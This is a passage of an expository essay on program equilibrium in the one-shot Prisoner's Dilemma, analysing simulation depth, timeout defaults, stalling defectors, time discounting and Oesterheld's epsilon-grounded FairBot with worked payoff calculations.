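A(B, 3)
    B(A, 2)
        A(B, 1)
            B(A, 0)  →  B's default
```

Player 1 plays B's default and, by symmetry, Player 2 plays A's default. If A defaults to cooperation and B to defection, A defects while B cooperates, so A exploits B. With the same defaults, if both start at 2, each run ends in the player's own default, and B exploits A. If A starts at 3 and B at 2, both runs end in B's default, so both players defect. As with budgets, two programs that share a default always play it.

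The counter works only if both authors have agreed that each program will accept a second input, treat it as the number of levels left, and pass on a smaller number. If B ignores the counter and runs A without one, A starts again from its usual number and the chain never ends. The chain can also go on forever if the programs count in different directions. Suppose A counts down and stops at 0, while B counts up and stops at 10. A receives 3 and passes on 2, B receives 2 and passes on 3, and this repeats forever. Agreeing on the meaning of one number is easier than agreeing on a whole text, as the exact-copy program required, but people who write their programs separately may still fail to do it.

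An author can avoid the need for agreement by putting the number in the program's own text. Let A₀ be a program that plays A's default. A₁ runs its opponent against A₀ and copies the result, A₂ runs its opponent against A₁, and so on. Let B₀, B₁, B₂ be a similar family. If Player 1 submits A₂ and Player 2 submits B₁, the two runs are:

```
Player 1:  A₂(B₁) → B₁(A₁) → A₁(B₀) → B₀(A₀)  →  B's default
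Player 2:  B₁(A₂) → A₂(B₀) → B₀(A₁)           →  B's default
```

Both programs play the default of the one with the lower number. If the numbers are equal, each plays its own default. The organiser of the 2011 contest adopted a similar rule, under which a program could not pass itself to a simulated opponent and the last program in the chain could not run any simulations.

This method has a weakness: A₂ never checks how its opponent plays against A₂. An opponent that recognises A₂ could defect against it and cooperate with A₁, and A₂ would copy the cooperation. The handed-down counter has a similar weakness if everyone knows the starting number, because a program that receives that number can detect that it is really playing rather than being simulated.

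Cooper and colleagues use a counter that doesn't reveal this. In one version of their design, all the programs receive the same long list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one smaller than a cutoff, ε. With a cutoff of 0.05, the list 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … gives a count of 3. If the count is 0, the program acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it removes one or more numbers from the front of the list and passes the rest to the programs it simulates. Removing 0.62 leaves a count of 2, so the count falls with every level and the simulations cannot go deeper than the original count.

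A program that receives a list with a count of 2 can't tell whether someone has shortened it, since the real programs also sometimes start with a count of 2. Cooper and colleagues proved that their programs finish with probability 1 even if each uses a different cutoff. They did this by tracking the count of the program with the smallest cutoff. That count falls at every level, and when it reaches 0, the next number on the list is below every program's cutoff, so any program that receives the list stops there.

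The programs still need a common interface, because each has to read the list in the same way and pass on a shortened version. If an opponent always passed on the same list with a count of 3, it would restart the countdown on each of its turns, and the simulations would never end.

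## Which action to play when time runs out

Authors who haven't agreed on a shared counter must rely on time limits, so each must choose a timeout default. A good default would let two limited simulators cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. The calculations below check each default against both requirements. They are original, as is the budget model they extend, and they use the same payoffs and simulation overhead of 2 as that model.

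### Defaulting to cooperation

Two limited simulators that default to cooperation always cooperate with each other, whatever their budgets. But an author can exploit them with a program that wastes time until the opponent's simulation must have run out, and then defects:

```
StallingDefector(opponent):
    waste 2,000 steps
    return Defect
```

Suppose the stalling defector plays against A, which has a budget of 3,000 steps and can therefore simulate 1,500 steps of its opponent. The simulated defector is still stalling when A's simulation ends, so A cooperates. The defector gets 5 and A gets 0. The defector's programmer doesn't have to guess how long to stall, because A's budget is written in its source code.

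A cap on a player's computing power can prevent this, but only for one of the two players. Suppose Player 1 can run a program for at most 3,000 steps and Player 2, who has a slower computer, for at most 1,000. They submit limited simulators A and B with these budgets, both of which default to cooperation. Any program Player 2 could submit finishes within 1,000 steps, so A can simulate it to the end in 2,000 steps and copy its action. Player 2 gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Player 2 has no reason to switch.

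B can simulate only the first 500 steps of Player 1's program, so Player 1 can replace A with a program that wastes 600 steps and then defects. B times out and cooperates, so Player 1 gets 5.

No pair of caps can keep both players from stalling. A can check everything Player 2 might submit only if Player 1's cap is more than twice Player 2's, and B can check everything Player 1 might submit only if Player 2's cap is more than twice Player 1's. These conditions can't both hold, and if the caps are equal, neither holds, so both players can stall.

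### Defaulting to defection

If A defaults to defection, a player no longer gains by stalling. When a defector stalls, A times out and defects, so the defector gets 1, whereas AlwaysCooperate would get 3 against A. This default rewards a player for cooperating quickly enough that A can simulate the whole run.

The case for defecting when time runs out came up in an online discussion of programs that read each other's code. One contributor imagined a rule that forces each player to decide within S steps. A player could then write a program that takes exactly S steps and is scrambled so that nobody can tell what it will do without running it to the end. An opponent with the same S steps would have no time left to act on the result of its simulation. Another contributor replied that the opponent should just defect, because the intention of the program's author was obvious. The first then asked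 about a program with a clever algorithm that happened to need all S steps. The reply was that a program isn't clever if other programs can't distinguish it from one that always defects.

This makes the author responsible for writing a program that others can check in time. TwoTests's author could do this by dropping a test. A limited simulator's author can't, because the program is slow only when its opponent is slow. When two limited simulators meet, each is slow because it is simulating the other, so both time out and defect.

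They aren't in equilibrium either, since a player could switch to AlwaysCooperate and get 3. But the other player could then switch to AlwaysDefect and get 5.

Giving the two programs different defaults doesn't help. With caps of 3,000 and 1,000, A copies B's default, so only Player 2's choice of default matters. If B defaults to cooperation, Player 1 can stall and exploit it. If B defaults to defection, A copies the defection and both players get 1.

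### Defaulting at random

An author could compromise by making the program cooperate with probability q after a timeout and defect otherwise. If two such programs have equal budgets, both time out, and each player gets on average

3q² + 5q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 3q − q².

Suppose a program that runs out of time cooperates with probability q and otherwise defects. A program that stalls such an opponent and then defects gets 5 if the opponent cooperates and 1 if it defects, so its average payoff is 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. If both programs instead run out of time and choose independently, each averages 3q² + 5q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 3q − q², where 3 is the payoff for mutual cooperation and cooperating against a defector pays 0. The stalling program therefore averages q + q² more, which is positive unless q is zero.

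A program gains by stalling because both programs then run out of time without learning anything about each other. The opponent will cooperate with probability q whatever the player does next, so the players face the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always gives the higher payoff. Any default has this weakness if programs use it in normal play.

The table shows one player's average payoff when the other submits a limited simulator with the given default. In the first payoff column, both players submit that program.

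| Probability of cooperating after a timeout | Same program | Stalling defector | AlwaysCooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| ½ | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| ¼ | 1.69 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In every row, at least one of the switches earns more than staying with the same program. This is true for every value of q, so two limited simulators are not in equilibrium under any default.

The prospects for cooperation are better if programs designed to cooperate rarely time out against each other. Suppose two simulators can finish 99 matches in 100 with mutual cooperation, and both time out in the remaining one. If they default to defection, each averages 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98. A player who switches to a stalling defector gets only 1. Switching to AlwaysCooperate gains 0.02 but leaves the player open to an opponent who always defects.

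Cooperating by default is unsafe however rare such timeouts are, because a defector can stall to cause one. The default doesn't have to be certain defection, though. Cooperating a quarter of the time would give a stalling defector an expected payoff of 2, well below 2.98.

A default action can be safe only if timeouts between cooperators are rare. Limited simulators don't meet this condition, because whenever two of them play, the one with the smaller time limit times out. Programs that sometimes cooperate without simulating can meet it, because the chain of simulations can then end without a timeout.

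### Charging for computing time

The rules of the game could penalize stalling instead of leaving programmers to deal with it. Fortnow's blog post *Discounted Time* (2008) proposes a way to penalize running time. Computer scientists usually treat a time limit as strict, so that solving a problem in one hour is a success and solving it in 61 minutes is a failure. Economists instead assume that a payment loses a little of its value with each period of delay. *Discounted Time* applies the same discounting to steps of computation.

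In the version for program games, Fortnow multiplies each player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the player's own program takes and δ is slightly less than 1 (he suggests about 1 − 10⁻¹²). Each extra step reduces the remaining payoff by the same fraction, however long the program has already run.

At that rate, the stalling defector's 2,000 wasted steps reduce its payoff of 5 by only about a hundred-millionth of a point. Stalling becomes worse than immediate cooperation only when 5δᵗ falls below 3, which takes about 510 billion steps. To deter stalling, a simulator would have to be able to run its opponent for that long.

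A heavier discount would deter shorter stalls but also hurt slow cooperators. Suppose the referee sets δ at about 0.99966, so that a stall of 1,500 steps reduces a payoff of 5 to 3. TwoTests, which takes 600 steps to answer, would then get 2.45 for mutual cooperation instead of 3. Two limited simulators with budgets of 3,000 steps and a default of cooperation would use all those steps and get only 1.08 each. If one player switched to a stalling defector, it would need just over 1,500 steps to outlast the other's simulation, and would get about 3.

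No discount rate fixes this, because stalling takes less time than simulating. A stalling defector can exhaust a budget of N steps by running for only a little over N/2. A simulator with the same budget runs for N steps before it stops, so it loses more to the discount and also gets the lower payoff. The discount removes the abrupt cutoff in the referee's rules but not the one in the opponent's program, which detects the stalling defector's move if it comes just before step 1,500 and misses it if it comes just after.

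The discount also favours the player with the faster computer if both players are equally impatient in real time. On a machine that is 100 times faster, each step reduces the player's payoff by about a hundredth as much, so the player can stall for 100 times as many steps with the same total loss.

Fortnow did get cooperation in this model, but with programs that have no time budget and therefore no default action. If the opponent's text matches the expected program, each program plays the agreed action without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the opponent for as long as necessary and then plays the action that hurts the opponent most. Stalling doesn't help a defector, because the simulation continues until the defector defects.

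An opponent that never finishes gets zero, so a player can't gain by submitting one. The program simulating it never finishes either, but the simulating program's author wrote it to deter such opponents and doesn't expect to meet them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program doesn't need the simulation, since defecting always hurts the opponent most.

The simulation matters more in another of Fortnow's examples, in which each player names a whole number. The player with the larger number wins 100, and a tie gives each player 50. The game has no Nash equilibrium in ordinary play, because a player can always gain by naming a larger number. In Fortnow's solution, both programs name 1 if they recognise each other. Against any other program, they simulate it and name a number one higher than its choice. A time limit would ruin this solution, since an opponent could run past the limit and then name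 a number larger than the one the simulating program plays by default.

These programs meet the condition on timeouts by simulating only outsiders. But two versions that differ by one space would simulate each other forever, and both players would get 0. Two exact-copy programs that differ by one space would instead get 1 each.

Discounting gives an author a sensible way to choose a budget. Fortnow illustrates this with chess, scoring a win as 100, a draw as 50 and a loss as 1. If perfect play requires searching every possible game, the search takes so long that the player would do better to resign immediately. A better strategy is to look a few moves ahead and stop when the delay from further search is likely to reduce the payoff more than better play would raise it. A simulator could use the same rule to decide when to stop simulating its opponent, but the rule doesn't determine what it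 should play then.

### Penalties for running over

A referee with a hard limit could count an overrun as defection. This hardly punishes a stalling defector, because it would have defected anyway. A program that loops forever would get 5 against a simulator that defaults to cooperation. The rule also scores a slow cooperator as a defector. If its opponent cooperates, the slow program gets 5 and the opponent gets 0, though both authors intended mutual cooperation.

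Disqualification with a payoff of zero is a stronger penalty, since any player can get at least 1 by defecting on time. It deters programs from exceeding the limit but not from stalling within it. If the limit is 10,000 steps, no simulator can follow its opponent for more than 5,000, so a defector can waste 6,000 steps and then defect without breaking any rule. A careful program that would have cooperated at step 10,001 gets zero.

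The rules must also specify what the opponent of a disqualified program receives. Fortnow's rule awards that opponent the highest payoff its action could have earned. Under a hard limit, this would give players a reason to make their opponents exceed the limit. A simulator with no budget of its own would need 12,000 steps to simulate the stalling defector's 6,000, so the referee would disqualify it and award the stalling defector 5. If the referee awarded 1 instead, stalling would earn no more than mutual defection, but a player who had cooperated on time would also get only 1 when its opponent exceeded the limit.

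Fortnow considered reducing both players' payoffs based on the total time used, or on the slower program's time, but didn't want to punish one player because the other's program ran for a long or infinite time. His rule doesn't entirely prevent this, because a program that simulates a slow opponent uses its own steps, which reduce its player's payoff.

Looping forever can also serve as a threat. Suppose one program simulates its opponent, defects if the opponent cooperates, and loops forever if the opponent defects. A player who submits AlwaysCooperate against it gets 0. Switching to AlwaysDefect would normally guarantee at least 1, but here the game would never end. If the theory considers only switches that let every program finish, the player has no better option, and the pair counts as an equilibrium with payoffs of 5 and 0.

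For simulation-based programs in general, Cooper and colleagues added a condition to exclude threats to loop forever. The programs must still finish if someone replaces one of them with any other program that finishes on every input where the original did. AlwaysDefect finishes on every input, so a program that loops in response to it breaks the condition. Under Fortnow's payoffs, a program that carries out the same threat gets zero, while the player who defected gets 5, less the discount.

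### When more computing power hurts

In the example with caps of 3,000 and 1,000 steps, Player 1 can use its greater computing power to exploit Player 2. But if Player 2 expects this, the extra power can leave Player 1 worse off. Gary Drescher described the same difficulty in a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about how to act when someone has predicted your choice.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. An agent that predictably takes only the second box gets $1,000,000, and one that predictably takes both gets $1,000.

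In Drescher's version, now called "agent simulates predictor", the predictor doesn't have enough computing power to simulate the agent, but it understands in general terms how the agent makes decisions. The agent simulates the predictor completely and learns whether the second box is full. Since its choice now seems to have no effect on the contents, it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can foresee this reasoning without simulating it, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent correctly predicts the empty box and gets $1,000. It would have done better if it made decisions in a way that led it to take only the second box and that the predictor could recognise.

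The outcome depends on how the two sides reason as well as on how much they can compute. In Vladimir Slepnev's formal model, both search for mathematical proofs about each other. The agent has weaker axioms but can search without limit, while the predictor has stronger axioms but can only search proofs up to a certain length. The agent can work out every step of the predictor's search but can't prove that the predictor's conclusions are reliable, so it treats the contents of the box as settled and takes both boxes. If the two swap methods, the agent can prove that the box is full exactly when it takes one box, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

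*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses another of Slepnev's examples, in which a human plays against an agent that can simulate the human perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor, and writes 9. The agent predicts the 9, and its best response is to write 1.

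Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a "first mover advantage" and find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. The human has this advantage even without writing first, because the agent's answer depends on the human's number and not the other way round. The human's choice is in effect already made when the agent responds.

The time limits create the same order among limited simulators. When A has more than twice B's budget, A waits for B's default and copies it, so Player 2 chooses the outcome for both. In the last section, B defaulted to defection, which is why raising A's budget could reduce A's payoff.

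Drescher's problem appears when Player 1 can choose any program and Player 2 anticipates the choice. Player 1 can see that B will time out and play its default whatever Player 1's program does after step 500. If that default is cooperation, Player 1 does best to stall and defect. Player 2, like the predictor, can foresee this without running anything, so Player 2 makes B default to defection. Both players then get 1.

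If Player 1 had only 400 steps, B could simulate any program Player 1 submitted, and Player 1 would do best to cooperate with B. But Player 2 might then be tempted to replace B with a program that takes too many steps for A to simulate. Newcomb's predictor has no such temptation, because its only goal is to predict correctly.

With 3,000 steps, Player 1 could reassure Player 2 by submitting a program that finishes in under 500, so that B can simulate all of it. AlwaysCooperate is fast enough, but Player 2 could then switch to AlwaysDefect and get 5. A program that simulates B and copies its action would remove that incentive to defect, but it is too slow, because B alone takes 1,000 steps to time out. A program that simulates its opponent until it gets an answer always takes longer than the opponent, so two simulators can't both get each other's answer unless one of them sometimes returns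 an action without waiting for a simulation to finish.

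## Cooperating at random without simulating

The ε-grounded FairBot sometimes returns an action without waiting, and it leaves the timing to chance. With a small probability, written ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it acts like the naive simulator:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    draw a random number between 0 and 1
    if the number is below ε:
        return Cooperate
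    else:
        return the result of running opponent
            with GroundedFairBot as its input
```

Several people proposed this program over the years. In the 2011 discussion of tournaments, one contributor suggested a program that cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise runs the other program's code. In 2013 another contributor wrote out the same idea and called it MimicBot. Jessica Taylor's NicerBot is the version for players with a reflective oracle. It uses the oracle, instead of a simulation, to cooperate exactly as often as its opponent does. Oesterheld gave the program its present name in *Robust program equilibrium* and extended the idea to other games.

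### One run from start to finish

Suppose both players submit a grounded FairBot, A and B, with ε = 0.05. Player 1's run might go like this:

```
A(B)                  draws 0.71, so it runs B
    B(A)              draws 0.33, so it runs A
        A(B)          draws 0.90, so it runs B
            B(A)      draws 0.02  →  Cooperate
```

The program at depth 3 draws a number below 0.05 and cooperates. Each program above it copies that action, so the real A cooperates. The computer determines Player 2's move in a separate run with new random numbers. That run might stop immediately or continue to depth 60, but either way it ends at a program that cooperates.

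A run reaches depth n only if all n programs above that depth draw numbers of at least ε, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.05, this probability is 0.60 for depth 10, 0.08 for depth 50 and 0.006 for depth 100. A run that never ended would have to reach every depth, so its probability is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ for every n. Since (1 − ε)ⁿ approaches zero as n grows, an endless run has probability zero, and the run finishes with probability 1. An endless series of high draws is still conceivable, just as a fair coin could land heads forever.

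The two programs also always cooperate. The only action written in a grounded FairBot's text is "cooperate", so it can defect only by copying a defection. A chain of only grounded FairBots never contains a defection to copy. Both players get 3, provided no time limit interrupts the run.

The same result follows from equations like those for the two copiers. Let x be the probability that A cooperates and y the probability that B does:

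x = ε + (1 − ε)y
y = ε + (1 − ε)x

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that x = y. Then x = ε + (1 − ε)x, which simplifies to εx = ε, so x = 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only solution for any positive ε, however small, so two NicerBots cooperate whichever reflective oracle they share. For two plain copiers, the only equation was a = b, which mutual defection also satisfies.

A stalling defector gains nothing by running slowly against a grounded FairBot, which has no budget and keeps simulating until the defector defects.

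### How deep the simulations go

Let d be the expected depth of a run. With probability ε the run stops at depth 0. Otherwise it starts a simulation, and the chain below that has the same expected depth again, so

d = (1 − ε)(1 + d), which gives d = (1 − ε)/ε.

With ε = 0.05, the expected depth is 0.95/0.05 = 19, or 20 programs including the real one. About half of all runs stop by depth 13, but a few very long ones raise the average. Halving ε roughly doubles the expected depth, and the number of steps can grow much faster than the depth if each simulation slows down the programs inside it.

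Filan thought this was wasteful, since the two programs' repeated calls to each other produce no new information. Oesterheld largely agreed, and suggested that a clever compiler, the software that prepares a program to run, could detect the pattern and draw the depth directly from the right distribution. For two grounded FairBots, it could skip drawing the depth too, because copying "cooperate" any number of times still gives "cooperate". The shortcut works only if the compiler detects what the opponent's code is doing; otherwise, the programs can still run the simulations in full.

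### How large ε can be

A larger ε shortens the run but makes the program easier to exploit. Against a grounded FairBot, AlwaysDefect gets 5 when FairBot cooperates without looking and 1 when it simulates, so its average payoff is

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is no more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 1/2.

That limit is not strict enough, because a program can also defect only occasionally, with probability q. The simulation and the actual game use separate random numbers, so the program may cooperate in one and defect in the other. FairBot defects only if it runs the simulation and the simulation ends in defection, which has probability (1 − ε)q.

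When q is small, the occasional defector gains about 2q, because it sometimes gets 5 instead of 3. It also loses about 3(1 − ε)q, because FairBot sometimes defects against it when it cooperates, and it gets 0 instead of 3. The gain outweighs the loss when 2 > 3(1 − ε), that is, when ε > 1/3.

For the exact payoff, let r = (1 − ε)q be the probability that FairBot defects. The occasional defector's average is then

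3(1 − q)(1 − r) + 5q(1 − r) + qr = 3 + 2q − 3r − qr = 3 − (1 − 3ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

If ε is at most 1/3, neither subtracted term is negative, and at least one is positive whenever q is. Any amount of defection therefore brings the average below 3. This covers every program that finishes with probability 1, because each has some fixed probability of defecting against FairBot. So two grounded FairBots with ε of at most 1/3 are in equilibrium.

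With ε = 0.4, a program that always defects gets only 2.6, but one that defects a sixth of the time gets about 3.02. The table shows how ε affects the depth of the run and the payoffs:

| ε | Expected depth | AlwaysDefect's payoff against FairBot | FairBot's payoff against AlwaysDefect | Best possible payoff against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 3, by cooperating |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 3, by cooperating |
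| 0.10 | 9 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 3, by cooperating |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 3, by cooperating |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.125, by defecting half the time |

The 2022 note by Oesterheld restates his earlier theorem with a limit of 2/3 instead of 1/3, because a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 points in the note rather than 5. Occasional defection then gains 1 point for every 3(1 − ε) it loses, so it is worthwhile only if ε is greater than 2/3. Always defecting earns 1 + 3ε on average, which also exceeds 3 only if ε is greater than 2/3. The two thresholds are the same because defecting in that game gains exactly 1 point, whatever the other player does. With a payoff of 5, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, so a program does better to defect rarely, while FairBot is still likely to cooperate. With Howard's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both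 thresholds are 1/2.

If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 6 or more and the other payoffs stay the same, no value of ε is small enough to make occasional defection unprofitable, because the defector gains at least 3 points for every 3(1 − ε) it loses. Two players who took turns exploiting each other in this game would average at least 3 points each, so mutual cooperation is no longer clearly the best outcome for the pair.

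### Programs with different values of ε

The two programs don't have to use the same ε. If A uses ε₁ and B uses ε₂, a run gets two levels deeper with probability (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂). This is less than 1 if either value is positive, so the run finishes with probability 1, and it still ends in cooperation. Oesterheld's theorem allows the values to differ and one of them to be zero. Each value limits what the other player can gain by defecting, so with a payoff of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, neither should exceed 1/3.

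A program with ε = 0 is simply a naive simulator. If Player 1 submits one and Player 2 submits a grounded FairBot, a run might look like this:

```
A(B)                  always runs B
    B(A)              draws 0.48, so it runs A
        A(B)          always runs B
            B(A)      draws 0.03  →  Cooperate
```

Only every other program can end the chain, so the chain takes about twice as long to end. With ε₂ = 0.05, the expected depth is 39 for Player 1's run and 38 for Player 2's. One grounded program is therefore enough to let a naive simulator finish, although the naive simulator would never finish against a copy of itself.

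Each author has a small reason to leave the grounding to the other. Against AlwaysDefect, the naive simulator gets 1 point, while a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 averages 0.95. But if both authors leave out the grounding, their programs never finish and they lose the 3 points from cooperation.

Grounding also ends the regress for pairs that don't reliably cooperate. The copier and the reverser had no consistent outcome and never finished. If a grounded FairBot replaces the copier, the chain ends when FairBot cooperates without simulating, and each reverser in the chain flips the action it receives. FairBot cooperates with probability 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.51, and the reverser with probability 0.49.

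Grounding can't stop a loop that never returns to the grounded program. If the opponent contains an endless loop of its own, FairBot cooperates without simulating in 5% of runs and waits forever in the other 95%.

### Tit for tat within one game

Oesterheld compared the grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

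Cooper and colleagues describe a chain of simulations as a simulated repeated game with a random number of rounds. The deepest program plays the first round and cooperates without having seen anything. Each program above it copies the move from the previous round, and the real program makes the final move. After each round, the game continues with probability 1 − ε, so with ε = 0.05 it lasts 20 rounds on average.

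Only the final round counts towards the actual payoff. Against tit for tat, an unconditional defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. The first round is also the last with probability ε, so the defector's expected payoff is 5ε + (1 − ε), the same as AlwaysDefect gets against the grounded FairBot.

The stricter limit on ε also has a counterpart in play against tit for tat. A player who defects once and then cooperates again gains 2 points in the round of the defection. Tit for tat copies the defection in the next round and the player loses 3 points, but that round happens only with probability 1 − ε. Defecting once therefore raises the player's expected score if 2 > 3(1 − ε), which is the same condition as for a program that defects occasionally.

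Oesterheld proved that programs built this way inherit properties of the strategy behind them. One is exploitability, or how far an opponent can outscore the strategy. Tit for tat falls 5 points behind an unconditional defector in the first round and never falls further behind. Against AlwaysDefect, the grounded FairBot averages 5ε points less than its opponent, or 0.25 points less with ε = 0.05.

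### Other opening moves and responses

The same construction works for other strategies that react only to the opponent's last move, and for other two-player games. Oesterheld calls the general program the ε-grounded π-bot, where π is the rule for responding to what the program sees:

```
GroundedBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return OpeningMove
    otherwise:
        seen = run opponent with GroundedBot as its input
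        return Response(seen)
```

The grounded FairBot opens with cooperation and responds by copying its opponent. If both authors keep the copying rule but choose defection as the opening move, both programs always defect, because every chain of simulations ends in a defection.

The result is less clear-cut if the programs have different opening moves. Suppose both programs copy and both use ε = 0.05, but A opens with cooperation and B with defection. Each run ends when a program draws a number below 0.05. Each program draws first in its own run, so it is slightly more likely to be the one that ends it. A therefore cooperates with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49. Since the two runs are independent, one program often exploits the other.

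A more forgiving response can improve this. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentioned strategies that are slightly more cooperative than their opponent and so move gradually towards cooperation. Suppose that when A sees a defection, it cooperates anyway one time in ten. The probabilities then satisfy

x = 0.05 + 0.95(y + 0.1(1 − y))
y = 0.95x

The solution is x = 0.77 and y = 0.73, so a little forgiveness raises cooperation on both sides from about half to about three quarters. The change makes A easier to exploit, since AlwaysDefect now averages 1.58 against it instead of 1.20, still much less than 3.

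The π-bot can't use a strategy that needs more than the opponent's last move. Filan gave the example of "win-stay, lose-switch", which repeats its own previous move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. To play it, a program would have to simulate both its opponent and itself. Another example is "grim trigger", which needs the whole history because it defects forever once the opponent has defected.

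The proof that the run finishes may fail when a program runs more than one simulation per call. As *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out, each call to a grounded FairBot leads to 1 − ε further calls on average, so the chain dies out. With two simulations per call, the average is 2(1 − ε), or 1.9 when ε = 0.05, so the number of calls grows. The same problem arises in games with three or more players.

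### Fresh random numbers

These results assume that every simulated copy draws its own random number. Ordinary software can easily break this assumption, because programs usually get their random numbers from a generator that calculates them from a starting value, called a seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers.

Suppose A and B both reset their generators to the same seed whenever they start, and the first number from that seed is 0.71:

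```
A(B)                  draws 0.71, so it runs B
    B(A)              draws 0.71, so it runs A
        A(B)          draws 0.71, so it runs B
            ...
```

With most fixed seeds, no copy ever draws a number below 0.05, so the run never ends. With about one seed in twenty, the first number is below 0.05, so both programs cooperate immediately in every game. Fixing the seed therefore turns a grounded FairBot into either a naive simulator or an unconditional cooperator. An opponent that reads the seed can find out which, and safely defect if the program always cooperates.

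The generator can start from a fixed seed if it continues its sequence from one simulation to the next instead of resetting. The first program then draws the first number, the program it simulates draws the second, and so on. The infinite regress recurs only if every copy draws the same number.

Oesterheld's 2022 note makes this requirement explicit. In its model, each program receives an endless string of random bits as its only source of randomness. A grounded FairBot cooperates outright if the first n bits are all zero, which has probability ε = 1/2ⁿ, or 1/16 when n = 4. If the program passed the same string to its opponent, and the opponent passed it back, each copy would read the same n bits, and unless they were all zero, the simulations would never end. A program can avoid this by giving its opponent a new string or the part of the string it hasn't read yet. Cooper and colleagues'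 shared list of random numbers also meets the requirement, because the list gets shorter at every level.

### Cooperating with unconditional cooperators

Like the naive simulator, the grounded FairBot fails to exploit AlwaysCooperate. Filan considered this a weakness because a good program should be able to take advantage of an opponent that would cooperate regardless. He pointed out that most things in a program's surroundings, such as a water bottle, aren't players at all, and that some people enter very simple programs in tournaments.

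Oesterheld replied that it depends on who wrote the opponent. A skilled author might submit AlwaysCooperate as part of a plan. He imagined a player who picks a program at random from this list:

- Program 0 always cooperates.
- Program 1 cooperates if its opponent cooperates with Program 0.
- Program 2 cooperates if its opponent cooperates with Program 1, and so on.

Suppose the player picks Program 0, which always cooperates, with probability 0.05, and each later program with 0.95 times the probability of the one before. An opponent that defects only against Program 0 gains 2 points 5% of the time, or 0.1 on average. But Program 1 then defects against this opponent, so the opponent loses 3 points 4.75% of the time, or about 0.14 on average. The opponent would have done better to cooperate with Program 0.

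This reply is persuasive only if such players are reasonably common. Oesterheld accepted that they probably aren't common in tournaments, where he expected authors to do better by exploiting simple programs. He also agreed that it would be good to have a program that could exploit unconditional cooperators and still cooperate robustly with itself.

Such a program is hard to write because it would have to determine whether its opponent would cooperate even if the program defected. In a repeated game, a player can test this by defecting once, but a program game has only one real move. One substitute is to run the opponent against AlwaysDefect first and defect if the opponent cooperates there.

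Simply adding this test to the grounded FairBot works badly, because a grounded program also cooperates with AlwaysDefect now and then. Suppose the new program still cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs the test before simulating its opponent as usual. When two copies meet, each test has a 5% chance of catching the other program in one of its random acts of cooperation and mistaking it for an unconditional cooperator. The program then defects, and the programs above it may copy the defection. If x is the probability that the new program cooperates with its own copy,

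x = ε + (1 − ε)²x, so x = 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.51.

The test has reduced the probability that two copies cooperate from 1 to about a half. The program can recover most of this loss by running the test twice and defecting only if the opponent cooperates both times. The probability of a mistake is then only 0.05² = 0.0025, and two copies cooperate about 95% of the time.

Repeating the test makes the result more reliable but doesn't change what it measures. An opponent that defects against AlwaysDefect and cooperates with every other program would pass the test, even though it would also have cooperated with a FairBot that defected.

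## Random grounding under a time limit

A grounded FairBot finishes with probability 1, but its running time has no upper bound. With ε = 0.05, about one run in 28,000 reaches depth 200. Whatever limit a referee sets, some runs will exceed it. An author who needs an answer in time has to add a budget and a timeout default:

```
BudgetedFairBot(opponent):
    draw a random number between 0 and 1
    if the number is below ε:
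        return Cooperate
    run opponent with BudgetedFairBot as its input,
        for as long as the budget lasts
    if the run returned an action:
        return that action
    else:
        return Default
```

The calculations below are original, except where a source is named, and use the same payoffs as before.

### How often the budget runs out

Suppose for now that simulation has no overhead, so every program in the chain takes equally long to draw its number and start the next one. We can then measure a budget in levels, where a budget of N levels gives N programs time to draw, including the program that has the budget. The budget runs out if all N numbers are at least ε, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ.

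With ε = 0.05, a budget of 90 levels runs out in about 1% of runs, and a budget of 30 levels in about 21%. If programs defect when they time out, two copies with 90 levels both cooperate in 98% of games, and two copies with 30 levels in 62%.

### One long budget and one short one

Let A have 90 levels and B have 30. Each program's timer starts when that program starts, as in the earlier model. If nobody draws a low number, Player 1's run goes like this:

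```
A(B)                  budget 90, draws 0.64, so it runs B
    B(A)              budget 30, draws 0.27, so it runs A
        A(B)          budget 90, draws 0.88, so it runs B
            ...       all draw 0.05 or more, down to depth 30
    B(A)              gives up and returns Defect
A(B)                  copies Defect, with 59 levels unused
```

B's budget ends both players' runs. The real B times out with probability 0.215. The real A defects if it draws a high number and the simulated B then times out, which has probability 0.95 × 0.215 = 0.204. The two runs are independent, so the outcomes are:

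| Outcome | Probability | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 62.5% | 3 | 3 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 17.1% | 0 | 5 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 16.0% | 5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 4.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Average payoff | | 2.72 | 2.77 |

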